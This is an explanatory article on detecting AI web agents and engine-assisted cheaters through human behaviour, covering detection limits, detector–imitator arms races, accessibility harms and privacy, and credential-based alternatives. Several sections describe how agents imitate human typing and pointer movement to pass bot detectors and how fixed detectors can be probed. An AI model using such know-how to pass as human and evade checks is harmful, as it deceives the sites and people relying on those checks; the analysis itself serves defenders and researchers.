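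An engine can learn to make more mistakes when time is short. *Otter* (2026) describes another engine that uses both the clock and the last 20 moves, which could help it reproduce some of the dependence between successive moves. But an engine can match the average human thinking time and still take an implausible amount of time over individual moves. The clock study also found that knowing which move a person chose improves predictions of how long they thought about it, so a detector could check whether each move fits the time spent on it.

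### What move times and long records still show

Someone who copies moves from a Go engine has to enter the opponent's move, wait for the engine's reply and then play it. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes the nearly constant delay that results. Players who choose their own moves usually reply quickly to an obvious move and think longer about a difficult one. The paper also notes that a player with a rating history is easier to catch, because a sudden rise in wins stands out.

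*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) tested how well a detector can identify engine use from a long record of games. In a simulation, a player consulted an engine on some of their 40 moves in each game, and the detector accumulated evidence over matches of up to 60 games. An honest player had at most a 1 percent chance of ever crossing the detection threshold. The detector was almost certain to catch a player who used the engine for a third of their moves, but it rarely caught one who used it for only a handful.

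The simulated cheat used very strong moves, which are presumably easier to detect than moves like Maia's. Even so, 60 games weren't enough to reveal light cheating from move quality alone, though a few well-timed engine moves can affect the result of a game.

### What the cases have in common

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that web agents using purpose-built imitation of human behavior passed released detectors as human, although the timing between their actions still differed from that of humans.

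In surveys and chess, imitation worked best against checks on a single answer or an overall average. Westwood's agent passed individual attention checks, and Maia makes about as many mistakes as people with the same rating. The remaining differences appeared when researchers looked at how behaviour changed with circumstances, such as a difficult sentence or little time left on the clock, or compared participants with one another. Finding such differences doesn't always require a long record. The Utrecht classifier worked on individual runs because the researchers knew in advance where people slow down.

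The evidence that long records help detect machines is much stronger in chess than in surveys. Anyone can replay published chess games and check the mistakes with an engine. Survey panels may have equally useful histories, but the companies own them, and the claim that an agent couldn't stay in a panel undetected for long comes largely from people with ties to those companies.

A longer record also helps only if the imitation still differs from human behavior. In the chess example, the player found the best move 60 percent of the time instead of the expected 50, which put them four standard deviations above expectation after 400 positions. At 55 percent, reaching four standard deviations would take 1,600 positions, because halving the difference quadruples the record needed. At 40 moves a game, that is 40 games instead of 10.

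Finally, the record belongs to an account, which may not always have the same user. Westwood points out that checking a participant's identity at the start of a survey doesn't guarantee that the same person completes it. A panel member with years of honest answers could have an agent take the next survey, and the panel would have only the data from that survey to detect the change.

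## Can a detector keep up with an imitator that improves?

As an imitator improves, its behaviour differs less from a person's. Whether a detector can still tell people from agents depends on how small the differences become and how much of a visitor's behaviour it observes. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland worked out this relationship for AI-written text, first in a result that was pessimistic about detection and then in an optimistic reply. The mathematics holds for any two kinds of data, so it also applies to typing and pointer movements.

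### A limit on every detector

Suppose the ticket shop sorts the pause before each visitor's first click into three lengths:

| Pause | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 40% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% |
| Long | 30% | 20% |

Each column is a distribution. The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the sum of the differences in each row, ignoring signs. Here it is (20 + 10 + 10) / 2 = 20 percentage points, or 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

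TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's recall and its false positive rate. If the shop flags every short pause, it catches 40 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 20 percent of the people, a gap of 20 points. No other rule that uses only this pause can do better. From this limit, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived one for the AUC:

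AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUC of 0.68. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the best detector for the table reaches 0.61. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection will get harder as models write more like people. Someone could also deliberately reduce the total variation distance, a measure of how much the distributions of human and AI text differ, by training a model to imitate a particular group of people.

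The ceiling applies even to a detector that knows both distributions perfectly, and real detectors can fall far below it. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* describes a test of OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent. Operator clicked the exact centre of its targets and repeatedly pasted text. Although this behaviour was clearly different from a person's, reCAPTCHA v3 still gave it a high "human" score.

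### Adding up small differences

A website usually records more than one action per visitor. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the ceiling is too pessimistic when a detector has many samples, such as all the posts from one Twitter account. If the posts are independent and the human and AI distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of posts needed for a given AUC is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post.

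Suppose an agent's pauses are 0.125 standard deviations shorter than people's on average, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Over n independent actions, the total difference grows n-fold but the random variation grows only √n-fold, so the combined difference is 0.125 × √n standard deviations. The AUC is Φ(0.125 × √n / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

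| Independent actions | Combined difference (standard deviations) | AUC | Recall at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.54 | 3% |
| 46 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 21% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 67% |

Entering 40 characters in a form takes about 47 key presses at the average rate of corrections in Dhakal and colleagues' typing study. The second row covers the 46 gaps between those presses. With so little typing, even the best possible detector would catch only about one agent in nine.

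As in the chess example, halving the difference quadruples the number of actions needed. If the difference is zero, the AUC stays at 0.5 however long the session lasts. Chakraborty and colleagues accept this exception but think exactly identical distributions are rare. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that covers both results, also concludes that more samples make detection much more feasible. But a website can't ask for more samples and gets only the actions the visitor's task requires.

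### When one action predicts the next

The table assumes that a visitor's actions are independent, but they aren't. Someone in a hurry does everything quickly, so a second short pause adds little information to the first.

Suppose any two actions in a session have a correlation of 0.05 because each visitor has a habitual pace. A session of n actions then provides as much information as n / (1 + 0.05 × (n − 1)) independent actions. For 400 actions that is about 19, and the AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.65. A longer session hardly helps, because no session can provide more information than 20 independent actions. More actions give a more precise measure of the visitor's pace, but a slightly fast visitor could still be either an agent or a fast person.

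Dependence between actions hurts detection less when it fades with time. If neighbouring actions have a correlation of 0.5 and this halves with each further step, 400 actions provide about as much information as 133 independent ones, and the AUC is 0.85. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples, but more data can keep improving detection only if later actions add new information.

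### Copying a gesture and copying a session

A detector can also catch an imitator by checking how its answers depend on one another. Before they sold bot detection, Roundtable's founders asked participants in online studies to guess the average high temperature in Boston for each month. People made mistakes, but their guesses followed the seasons. Bots' guesses were either too accurate or completely random. A bot could instead draw each month's answer from real people's answers for that month. Each guess would then be one a person had given, but the guesses would vary more erratically from month to month than one person's would, because someone who guesses too high for January probably does so for February as well.

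Suppose, for example, that half of people's pauses are short and half are long, and that each pause matches the one before it 80 percent of the time. A program picks short or long at random, with equal odds. The total variation distance (TV) between the person and the program is zero for a single pause, so one pause can't distinguish them. For two pauses in a row, the TV is 0.3. Over 100 successive pairs, a person switches between short and long about 20 times and the program about 50, which makes them easy to tell apart.

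The total variation distance (TV) between human and imitated sessions is at least as large as the TV between any of their parts. An imitator of whole sessions therefore has to reproduce both the individual gestures and the relations between them, which takes far more data to learn. If a program sorts the gaps between key presses into ten lengths, there are ten possibilities for one gap and 100,000 for five in a row. The detector's developer can't learn all of these either, but needs to find only one relation that the imitator got wrong. Changing one feature of an agent's behavior can create such an error, and Fayolle and colleagues found that concealment often made agents easier to detect.

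This is the best argument for the claim Elmore makes for Cloudflare's Precursor, that human behaviour is hard to fake over a whole session. The mathematics supports the idea that faking gets harder as a session gets longer, but it doesn't establish how much harder.

It also assumes that a single person or agent produces the whole session. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, from Cloudflare, reports that behaviour in Precursor's data often shifts from human to agent and back. Suppose an agent performs 40 of a session's 400 actions, again with a difference of 0.125 and independent actions. A detector that averages over the session gets an AUC of 0.57, while one that examines only those 40 actions gets 0.71. So in mixed sessions a detector does better by looking for the point where the behaviour changes, which is harder than judging the session as a whole.

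### How each side adapts

Detectors usually start out trained on existing agents. The classifier in *FP-Agent*, for example, can identify only the agents in its training data, so someone has to collect and label a new agent's sessions before the classifier can be trained to identify it.

Someone who wants an agent to pass as human adjusts it until the detector accepts it. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, the August 2026 announcement of a new Cloudflare detection engine, Pope explains that a fixed detector makes this easier. It always gives the same answer to the same behaviour, so an attacker can find its limits with enough attempts. Pope writes that attackers change their methods in days, while a detection model may wait months for an update. Lee and Elmore say that bots adapt within hours or even minutes. The detectors that Nilforushan and colleagues' agents passed were also fixed,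 since they had already been released.

The site can respond by making the detector harder to study. Cloudflare assembles a new version of Precursor's script for each page it delivers. Adaptive Intelligence can recognise a bot by some sign without visibly reacting, so the bot's developer has no reason to remove the sign. Cloudflare is also planning "disposable" rules, each aimed at one attack and withdrawn at a random time. It also plans to vary its response to suspected bots, randomly blocking them, challenging them or letting them through.

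These methods delay the imitator in finding out what the detector has picked up, but they don't change the total variation distance (TV). Random responses also let in some bots that the site had recognised. Secrecy helps less against an imitator that copies people instead of studying the detector, because a model trained on full recordings of human behaviour may match measures that its developer has never heard of.

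Replacing one measure with another works only if the new one carries separate information. The measures Choudhary and colleagues used overlapped, so a detector could still work if one failed. But they depended largely on the control software, so a developer who changed that software might make several useless at once.

The last step is retraining, which Adaptive Intelligence does continuously on live traffic, and then the cycle begins again. Each new version first scores visits alongside the current one without affecting visitors, and Cloudflare doesn't deploy it if it would score real people worse. The engine also keeps a memory of old attacks, so an attacker can't avoid detection by switching back and forth between two disguises. At launch, only the continuous retraining was running, and the disposable rules were still to come.

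Retraining a detector works only if the labels are right. Cloudflare checks new versions of its detector partly by how often visitors solve its challenges, but many agents can solve puzzles too. If a successful imitator's sessions were labeled human in the training data, the next version could be more likely to accept it.

### Who has more recordings of people?

Detectors and imitators both need data on how people behave, and few imitators could collect data comparable to Cloudflare's. Cloudflare handles more than a trillion requests a day, and its Turnstile check runs nearly three billion times a day. Over 24 hours in August 2026, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 domains. A site's own records also show how people behave on its pages, which general recordings don't.

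Companies that train agents are building their own collections of recorded computer use, mostly to make the agents better at using computers. One such company describes its model FDM-1 on its website, si.inc. Contractors labelled 40,000 hours of screen recordings with the actions behind them. The company used these to train a first model to infer key presses and mouse movements from any recording, and that model then labelled 11 million hours of video. FDM-1 was trained on the labelled video to predict the next key press or mouse movement.

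Actions inferred from a recording are less precise than logged ones. A recording with 30 frames a second can't show whether someone held a key for 95 or 110 milliseconds, but a website's script can measure that difference. A model trained on inferred actions could therefore learn when people scroll, hesitate or go back without learning the finer rhythm of their typing.

An employer can log that rhythm directly. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) describes a Meta programme that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach its models routine skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it, partly because it might capture passwords and credit card details. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data,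 and it was still suspended in September 2026. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings. The episode suggests that detailed recordings of people are hard to collect openly, even for an employer.

An imitator can learn from human data alone, but a detector does much better with examples of the imitation, as Acien and colleagues found for mouse movements. So even a detector with a lot of human data is at a disadvantage against a new imitator until somebody notices and labels the imitator's first sessions.

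### Making imitation cost more than it earns

A detector can be useful even if determined imitators get past it. In *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, Roundtable co-founder Agrawal answers the objection that behavioural detection is a losing arms race. Agrawal accepts that some models will eventually imitate human keystrokes, but aims to make a forgery cost more than it is worth. Pope also assumes that a determined attacker will get through, and wants to make the attack too slow and expensive to continue.

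Suppose each attempt costs c, each success earns g, and the detector's recall is r. On average the operator makes a profit if:

(1 − r) × g > c

Westwood estimates that it costs about 5 cents to have an agent complete a survey that pays $1.50. If the detector had a recall of 67 percent, as in the table above for 400 actions, the operator would still take in an average of about 50 cents per attempt before costs. Recall would have to exceed about 97 percent to make running the agent unprofitable. But if convincing imitation raised the cost to 60 cents per attempt, a recall of 67 percent would be enough. The same recall would also be enough at 5 cents per attempt if the operator lost an account worth 70 cents each time the detector caught the agent.

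Imperfect detection works best where attempts are expensive or being caught has consequences, and worst where a single success is valuable. If a scalper can make $200 by reselling a concert ticket and a detector catches 67 percent of attempts, the scalper can spend up to $66 on each attempt without losing money on average.

Agrawal also argues that behaviour is cheap to measure but expensive to forge across millions of sessions. Whether forging is expensive depends on which costs repeat. Imitation software may take a lot of work to write, but copying it costs almost nothing, and Pope notes that some attackers sell their methods as a service. If the software costs $50,000 to develop and works for a million sessions, the cost is 5 cents per session. If the detector changes after 10,000 sessions and the attacker has to start again, the cost is $5 per session. The cost argument is therefore stronger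 for a detector that keeps changing than for one that is hard to beat but stays the same.

Changing a detector is risky for the defender too, because every new rule could turn real customers away. Pope considers that worse than letting in an occasional bot, so Cloudflare tests new versions before using them. Cloudflare and Roundtable both sell detection, and neither supports the argument with a measurement of what imitation costs.

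Agrawal also argues that an attacker would have to imitate one particular person consistently over time. That is a strong defence for a bank that has years of data on how a customer types. It does little for the ticket shop when a visitor arrives for the first time, because the attacker can imitate any plausible person.

### Do more capable models behave less like people?

Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy think detection will get easier with time. In Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, they argue that people and language models work under different constraints, and that scaling up the models will widen the gap. People can attend to only a few things at once, discard most of what they see, and often have to act before they have thought a problem through. A model takes in its whole input in parallel, has learned from far more text than anybody could read, and can get more computing power whenever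 its developer pays for it. A better model will remember long lists of digits that people will always struggle with.

As evidence, they cite two studies in which newer or larger models did not necessarily agree more with human answers. This counts against the idea that scale automatically makes models more human-like, but it doesn't show that scale makes them less human-like.

TV compares what visitors do, not how they produce that behaviour. A replayed recording of a person contains only human movements, even though the replay involves no thinking. Differences between the constraints on people and agents therefore help a detector only if they affect behaviour. They probably do when an agent doesn't try to seem human, and a faster, more accurate version may stand out even more. But an agent that is trying to imitate people can use its greater ability to predict what a person would do, including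 the mistakes a person would make.

*FP-Agent* predicts an arms race in which the gap "may narrow" as agents get better at imitation. This is a forecast rather than a finding, because none of the seven agents in the study tried to avoid detection as shipped. When a pointer jumps straight to a button, a single click is almost enough to identify an agent among people using a mouse. If agents stop making that jump, a site may be left with small differences like those in the table, and need hundreds of actions to identify an agent.

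Another argument is that any measure that separates people from agents can become a training target. Rmus and colleagues make this point, although three of the four also wrote the Roundtable essay. Training an agent to match people on one measure may not make it more like them on others, and in the researchers' experiment most of the gain from such training disappeared on a new task. They suggest generating new tasks automatically so that an imitator can't prepare for them. This could work for a site that sets its visitors tasks, but a shop that relies on invisible scoring can't keep changing what people do to buy a ticket.

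A site also can't keep inventing new measures of behaviour forever. Each one is a calculation from the same log of clicks, key presses, scrolls and pointer positions, and no calculation can increase the TV between two sets of logs. If an imitator matched the full human log, including how all its parts relate to each other, every measure of it would fail. An imitator doesn't need to come that close to pass on a short form. With the small difference in the example and a 2 percent false positive rate, about eight in nine agents would get through after making 47 key presses.

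## Whom do behavioural tests wrongly reject, and what do they record?

A detector with a low false positive rate can still wrongly flag many people, and it can flag some groups much more often than others.

### Why so many flagged visitors are people

Suppose the ticket shop has 1,000,000 sessions, 2 percent of them by agents, and its detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agent sessions and 9,800 of the 980,000 human sessions. About a third of the flagged sessions are therefore human, even though the detector flags only 1 percent of human sessions.

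| Situation | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% agents | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 0.2% agents | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |
| 2% agents that imitate better, same false positive rate | 7,300 | 9,800 | 57% |
| 2% agents that imitate better, same recall | 19,000 | 359,000 | 95% |

The last two rows assume that people's and agents' suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width and that better imitation halves the distance between the curves. The shop can then either miss almost two-thirds of the agents or flag more than a third of its customers.

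Even a mild response to a flag, such as a CAPTCHA, takes up people's time. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the organisation that sets web standards, cites Cloudflare's estimate that a CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds on average. For 9,800 people, that adds up to 87 hours. W3C expects that people with disabilities typically need longer.

A single false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1 percent of the shop's human visitors use only a keyboard and the detector flags half of them. The 4,900 people flagged in this group make up half of all the false positives, while the rate for everyone else is 0.5 percent. A laboratory test with 50 or 100 participants might include one keyboard-only user or none.

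### Visitors who leave no pointer path

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 tasks on a Windows computer, such as putting a frying pan in an online shopping cart. Nearly all of the blind or low-vision people relied on a screen reader, which reads the contents of the screen aloud.

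| Average per task | Sighted | Blind or low-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse actions | 52 | 0 |
| Key presses | 21 | 179 |
| Time | 92 seconds | 211 seconds |

About 72 percent of the blind and low-vision participants' key presses were Tab or arrow keys, which move from one part of a page to the next. The participants often waited for the screen reader to finish speaking before they went on.

Detectors associate some of this behaviour with agents. In *FP-Agent*, a missing pointer path was among the strongest signs of an agent. Choudhary and colleagues found that two measures were nearly enough to identify agents, and one of them, pointer movements per second, is zero for someone who uses only the keyboard. Waiting for speech and then pressing several keys in a row could also resemble an agent's long pauses and short bursts.

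A detector could learn to tell screen reader users from agents, because an agent that jumps straight to a button doesn't need to press Tab dozens of times to reach it. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues restricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the keyboard, it completed 42 percent of the tasks instead of 78 percent, and it still didn't work the way screen reader users do. Pressing Tab many times could therefore be evidence that a user is human, at least when compared with agents of that generation. But the detector's training data would have to include screen reader users.

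Other visitors also depart from the typical pattern. Someone who dictates may enter a whole phrase at once, which looks like a paste. Someone with very limited movement may use a single switch, pressing it when the software highlights the right option. If the highlight moves at fixed intervals, the timing of the presses will be unusually regular. Far more people use autofill and password managers, which fill in fields without typing. Their logins may consist of one click, much like the brief human visits that Akamai's detector mistook for agents.

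*Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey, describes research in which people aged 16 to 29 typed faster than other age groups. Slower typing should help distinguish older visitors from agents that type too fast, but a pause of two or three seconds to find the next field could look like an agent's delay between actions. The effect of a tremor is harder to predict, because Elmore counts a slight tremor as a sign of a human hand but doesn't explain how Precursor treats one strong enough to make somebody miss a button.

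Friendly Captcha's *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* claims that Google's scoring treats the use of switches, eye-tracking software and voice navigation as anomalous, and that slower visitors often get lower scores. The company sells a competing product and gives no figures. Error rates seem to have been published for people with visual impairments, but not for users of these tools, slower visitors, older people or people with tremor.

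### Two surveys with different results

To test reCAPTCHA, Berton, Gaggi and colleagues at the University of Padua gave 352 people, about half of them visually impaired, a ten-page survey with a CAPTCHA on each page (*Are CAPTCHAs preventing robotic intrusion or accessibility for impaired users?*, 2020). Anyone who failed a CAPTCHA three times could continue anyway.

Visually impaired participants had the most trouble on a page that used reCAPTCHA v3, the invisible version, where they failed about 40 percent of the time. They did better on v3 pages with fewer questions. The researchers suggest that Google's software mistook these participants for bots more often when it analysed more of their behaviour. If so, longer observation could wrongly reject more people who behave unusually, whereas Elmore expects it to spare real visitors. Twenty-seven percent of the visually impaired participants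 abandoned the survey, compared with 15 percent of the others.

*A study on Accessibility of Google ReCAPTCHA Systems* (Gaggi, 2022) also reports a shorter survey of 479 people, 194 of them visually impaired. This time 99.4 percent of participants passed reCAPTCHA v3, with no clear difference between the groups. Mouse users still did better on the "I'm not a robot" checkbox. On one page, visually impaired participants failed it an average of 0.31 times each, compared with 0.12 for the others.

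Google may have improved v3 between the surveys, but the participants' devices also changed. More than half of the people in the second survey used a smartphone, which produces no mouse path, and the first survey had not considered smartphones. Age may explain part of the gap in the first survey, because 53 percent of the visually impaired participants were over 45, compared with 15 percent of the others.

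Everyone who passed v3 in the second survey got the same score, 0.9, so the score may have depended very little on how they moved. Gaggi did not test whether v3 keeps bots out. A filter that accepts nearly everyone will treat people with disabilities fairly, but it may also admit agents, as v3 did in several of the tests described earlier. To judge a detector, researchers need its false positive rate for each group and its recall at the same threshold. Both surveys are too old to show how current products perform.

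### What happens after a wrong score

W3C welcomes invisible scoring because it gives visitors no task to fail, but worries that site owners may respond to an unclear score with an ordinary puzzle. *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), a page on the Luxembourg government site accessibilite.public.lu, cites a 2024 survey in which screen reader users still ranked CAPTCHAs as the web's biggest accessibility problem. Puzzles that require aligning images are also hard for people with motor disabilities. The people whose behaviour looks most unusual may therefore be the least able to prove they are human by solving a puzzle.

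Audio puzzles don't always make these tests accessible to blind people. According to W3C, the older reCAPTCHA v2 sometimes withheld its audio version and displayed a message that the visitor's computer might be sending automated queries. Some blind people who had relied on the audio could then go no further. Even after a visitor passes a test, Cloudflare's Precursor can withdraw their clearance and trigger another challenge during the same session, according to the product's documentation.

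A site can't easily exempt screen reader users, because browsers don't tell websites whether a screen reader is running, and a bot could claim the exemption. W3C reports that people with disabilities usually oppose proposals for a register of disabled users, because it would threaten their privacy and could stigmatise them. It recommends letting users choose from several kinds of check. Companies could still recruit volunteers through disability organisations, as Gaggi did, and measure the checks' error rates without identifying disabled customers.

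### When a person and an agent share a session

WebDecoy's *Who finished the form?* describes a customer who starts a return request, types the order number and then lets an assistant complete the form. If the shop labels the whole visit as a bot, it also rejects the customer who began it. WebDecoy, which sells bot detection, now examines short stretches of a session for a possible handoff. This is difficult because people's own behaviour also changes during a session, so someone who types in several fields and then clicks "next" may seem to have handed over. Even correctly detecting when a handoff happened doesn't show whether the customer authorised the agent.

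Some customers will probably share sessions with agents much more often than others. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Deja and colleagues (2026) gave people a website-editing system that they could operate themselves or through an assistant. The main benefit of delegating seemed to be less effort rather than more speed. How much people delegated depended more on the person than on the task, so a shop that blocks agents may turn away the same customers repeatedly.

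An agent may be the easiest way for some of them to use a computer. In *Are We There Yet?*, a three-week study by Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), eight blind people gave 1,258 commands across 12 desktop applications to an agent that worked with their screen readers. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, completed only 52.5 percent of the commands. Newer models probably do better, but whenever an agent fails, its user may have to take over, which produces another mixed session.

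The usual accuracy figures don't count the harm to these users. If the shop's detector flags an agent buying a ticket for a blind customer, the detector's recall rises and its false positive rate stays the same, but the customer doesn't get the ticket. Even a perfect detector would have this problem, which only a different policy towards agents could solve.

### What typing reveals about health

The records a site uses to recognise a person can also reveal things about that person. A session with no mouse movement and many Tab presses may mean the visitor is blind or has difficulty using a mouse, though some people prefer the keyboard.

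Medical researchers have studied typing for signs of Parkinson's disease, which slows movement and can affect one hand more than the other. In *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement while typing*, software recorded the timing of participants' keystrokes as they typed normally throughout the day. The features studied included how long they held each key, how long they took to reach the next one, and how the two hands differed.

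*Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology to Measure Free-Living Symptom and Activity Outcomes in Parkinson's Disease* describes a study by Adams and colleagues in which key timing correctly identified 96 percent of people with early Parkinson's and 97 percent of those without it. Another method did much worse in people's homes, where the corresponding figures were 73 and 69 percent. *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* reports similar results for a method based on hold time, with an AUC of 0.83 in a clinic and 0.76 at home.

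Neither method is accurate enough for a website to diagnose its visitors. If one visitor in 100 had Parkinson's, the more accurate method would flag 96 people with the disease and 297 without it among every 10,000 visitors. The less accurate method would flag 73 with it and 3,069 without it. But an insurer or advertiser might not need a diagnosis, and a visitor flagged by the more accurate method would be 24 times as likely as the average visitor to have the disease.

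Researchers have also studied conditions other than Parkinson's this way. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* reviews 41 studies: 25 on Parkinson's, six on mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, and ten on psychiatric disorders. Typing can also give clues to a person's age and gender. *Keystroke Dynamics* reports a best F1 score of 0.73 for each.

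A ticket order with 47 key presses contains far less information than a day's typing. The risk is greater if people write on a site every day, or if a company combines one person's records from many visits.

### What companies keep and what the law covers

Precursor doesn't record which keys a visitor presses. This helps protect passwords and messages but doesn't remove the health information. The studies in the 41-study review also relied on the timing of key presses.

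Elmore writes that Cloudflare evaluates "aggregate patterns" and doesn't tie them to accounts, login identities or persistent profiles. Aggregation gives limited protection, because an average hold time is an aggregate and can carry information about health. Keeping the data separate from accounts and profiles protects people more, because it makes a long record of one person harder to build. The announcement doesn't state how long Cloudflare keeps the timing data. There is no evidence that Cloudflare uses the data to infer anything about health.

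In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data, and to biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone uniquely. Biometric data can include behaviour. The biometric rule probably covers a bank that checks a customer's typing rhythm against earlier logins, but not a shop that only checks whether a visitor is human.

The shop still needs a legal basis for processing personal data. CookieYes, which sells privacy software, suggests "legitimate interests" as a possible basis. To rely on it, the shop must need the data for its purpose and weigh that purpose against the visitor's rights. *How to prevent data extraction bots from collecting publicly available data*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, warns that blocking measures can be intrusive and still fail. *Balancing Security and Privacy* adds that a false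 positive can lead to a suspended account or a report to the authorities.

It is less clear whether key timings count as health data if nobody uses them to infer a condition. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive if they reveal a protected fact indirectly. In that case, a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. The same reasoning might extend to key timings, but a company could reply that it never makes the inference.

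The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the state. California's *SB 1223* lists "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric information, but only when they contain identifying information and a company uses them, or intends to use them, to establish someone's identity. Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue companies directly, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but doesn't mention typing.

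Under the European and Californian biometric rules, the status of a record of key presses can therefore depend on what a company does with it. Visitors can't check how the company uses the record, and CyberInsider points out that they may not even know Precursor is monitoring them unless the site's privacy notice mentions it.

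## What other evidence could show that a person is present?

If a ticket shop had other evidence that its customers were people, it could record less about how they type and would turn away fewer people who move unusually. Most of the alternatives use digital signatures. The holder of a secret key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The methods differ mainly in whether they give a secret key to an agent's operator, a device or a person.

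### Agents that sign their requests

Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol that lets agents identify themselves to websites. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. Any program can copy a well-known agent's name, but it needs the secret key to produce that agent's signature. Cloudflare uses this method to recognise what it calls signed agents, which act on a user's instructions.

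A valid signature shows which operator's key signed a request, but not what produced the request. In *ACAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a person, a simple script and an AI agent could all hold the same credential.

Two other systems build on such signatures. Google's reCAPTCHA classifies visitors as agents if they declare themselves, then scores their behaviour to distinguish, for example, a customer's personal agent from a ticket scalper's fleet of agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop link a registered agent to a customer and control the payment. This could help establish whether the customer authorised the agent, which behaviour can't show.

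An agent can omit its signature, so a missing one is not evidence of a person. The ticket shop could admit signed agents, but it would still need another way to tell whether an unsigned visitor is a person.

### Devices that prove they are genuine

Device attestation means that a phone or computer proves it is genuine hardware from a known manufacturer. To protect the owner's privacy, the website can accept a private token instead of dealing with the device directly:

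1. The ticket shop's page asks the browser for a token.
2. The device uses a key in its hardware to prove to its manufacturer that it is genuine.
3. A token issuer that trusts the manufacturer signs a token without seeing the token's serial number.
4. The browser passes the token to the shop, which checks the issuer's signature.

Since the issuer never saw the token's serial number, it can't later work out which device visited the shop. The customer doesn't have to do anything. But the token only shows that the laptop is genuine, which is also true when an agent is using it. Tokens mainly help against large numbers of bots, because an issuer can limit how many tokens each device gets. People with old or unusual devices may not be able to get one, so the shop would need another check for them.

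Signing in with a passkey also requires an action by the visitor. A passkey is a secret key that the visitor's device or password manager stores for one website. The website sends a random number, and the device asks its owner for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN before signing the number with the key. The fingerprint or face scan stays on the device.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued in a podcast that Face ID and Touch ID require a person to be there, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*. In a later announcement quoted by Biometric Update, Reddit said more cautiously that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something". One person can also create passkeys for many accounts, so a website can't use them to count people.

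### One credential per person

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a unique person, ideally without showing which one. Adler and colleagues' 2024 proposal for personhood credentials mainly requires that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that neither the issuer nor the websites be able to link the holder's activity on different sites.

These requirements seem to conflict, since a website has to notice when the same person opens a second account. One solution is for the holder's phone to use a single secret to calculate a different pseudonym for each website. The ticket shop would always get the same pseudonym from each customer, so it could limit that customer to four tickets. A forum would get a different one, and the two sites couldn't match them. If the shop banned a pseudonym, its holder couldn't use the same credential to create another for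 that shop.

World ID is a commercial system of this kind. An orb-shaped device photographs a person's face and eyes, the system checks whether they have already enrolled, and an app on their phone holds the credential. The photographs are necessary to detect someone enrolling twice, but people have to trust the company with these unusually sensitive images.

The oldest alternative is to check identity documents. A visitor typically photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie. A checking service examines the document, compares the faces and reports the result to the website. The check can link an account to a legal name, which helps a bank, but the ticket shop may not need to know who its customers are. It also excludes people who have no suitable document or don't want to show one.

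### Who is using the credential?

Three cases show where each method fails. In the first, an agent works alone and doesn't declare itself. In the second, a person lends or sells a credential to someone who runs bots. In the third, a customer lets an agent use their own laptop.

| Evidence | Undeclared agent working alone | Lent or sold credential | Agent on the customer's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
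| Signed requests | Doesn't sign, so the check misses it | Works until the operator withdraws the key | Recognised only if it signs |
| Device token | Fails without an approved device | A borrowed device still gets tokens | Passes |
| Passkey | Usually fails if nobody unlocks the device | Passes if the owner unlocks it for the bot | Passes once the customer unlocks it |
| Personhood credential | Fails without a credential | Passes, but only as one person per site | Passes if the customer presents it |
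| Identity document | Fails without a convincing document and face | Passes, but under the seller's name | Passes after the customer completes the check |

In the last case, every method designed to show that a person is present can give a correct result without showing the shop whether a person is choosing the clicks. The laptop is genuine and the customer is a real, unique person who may even be sitting in front of it, but the agent is choosing what to click. A website could ask for a fingerprint again at checkout, which would show that someone approved the purchase but not who picked the seats.

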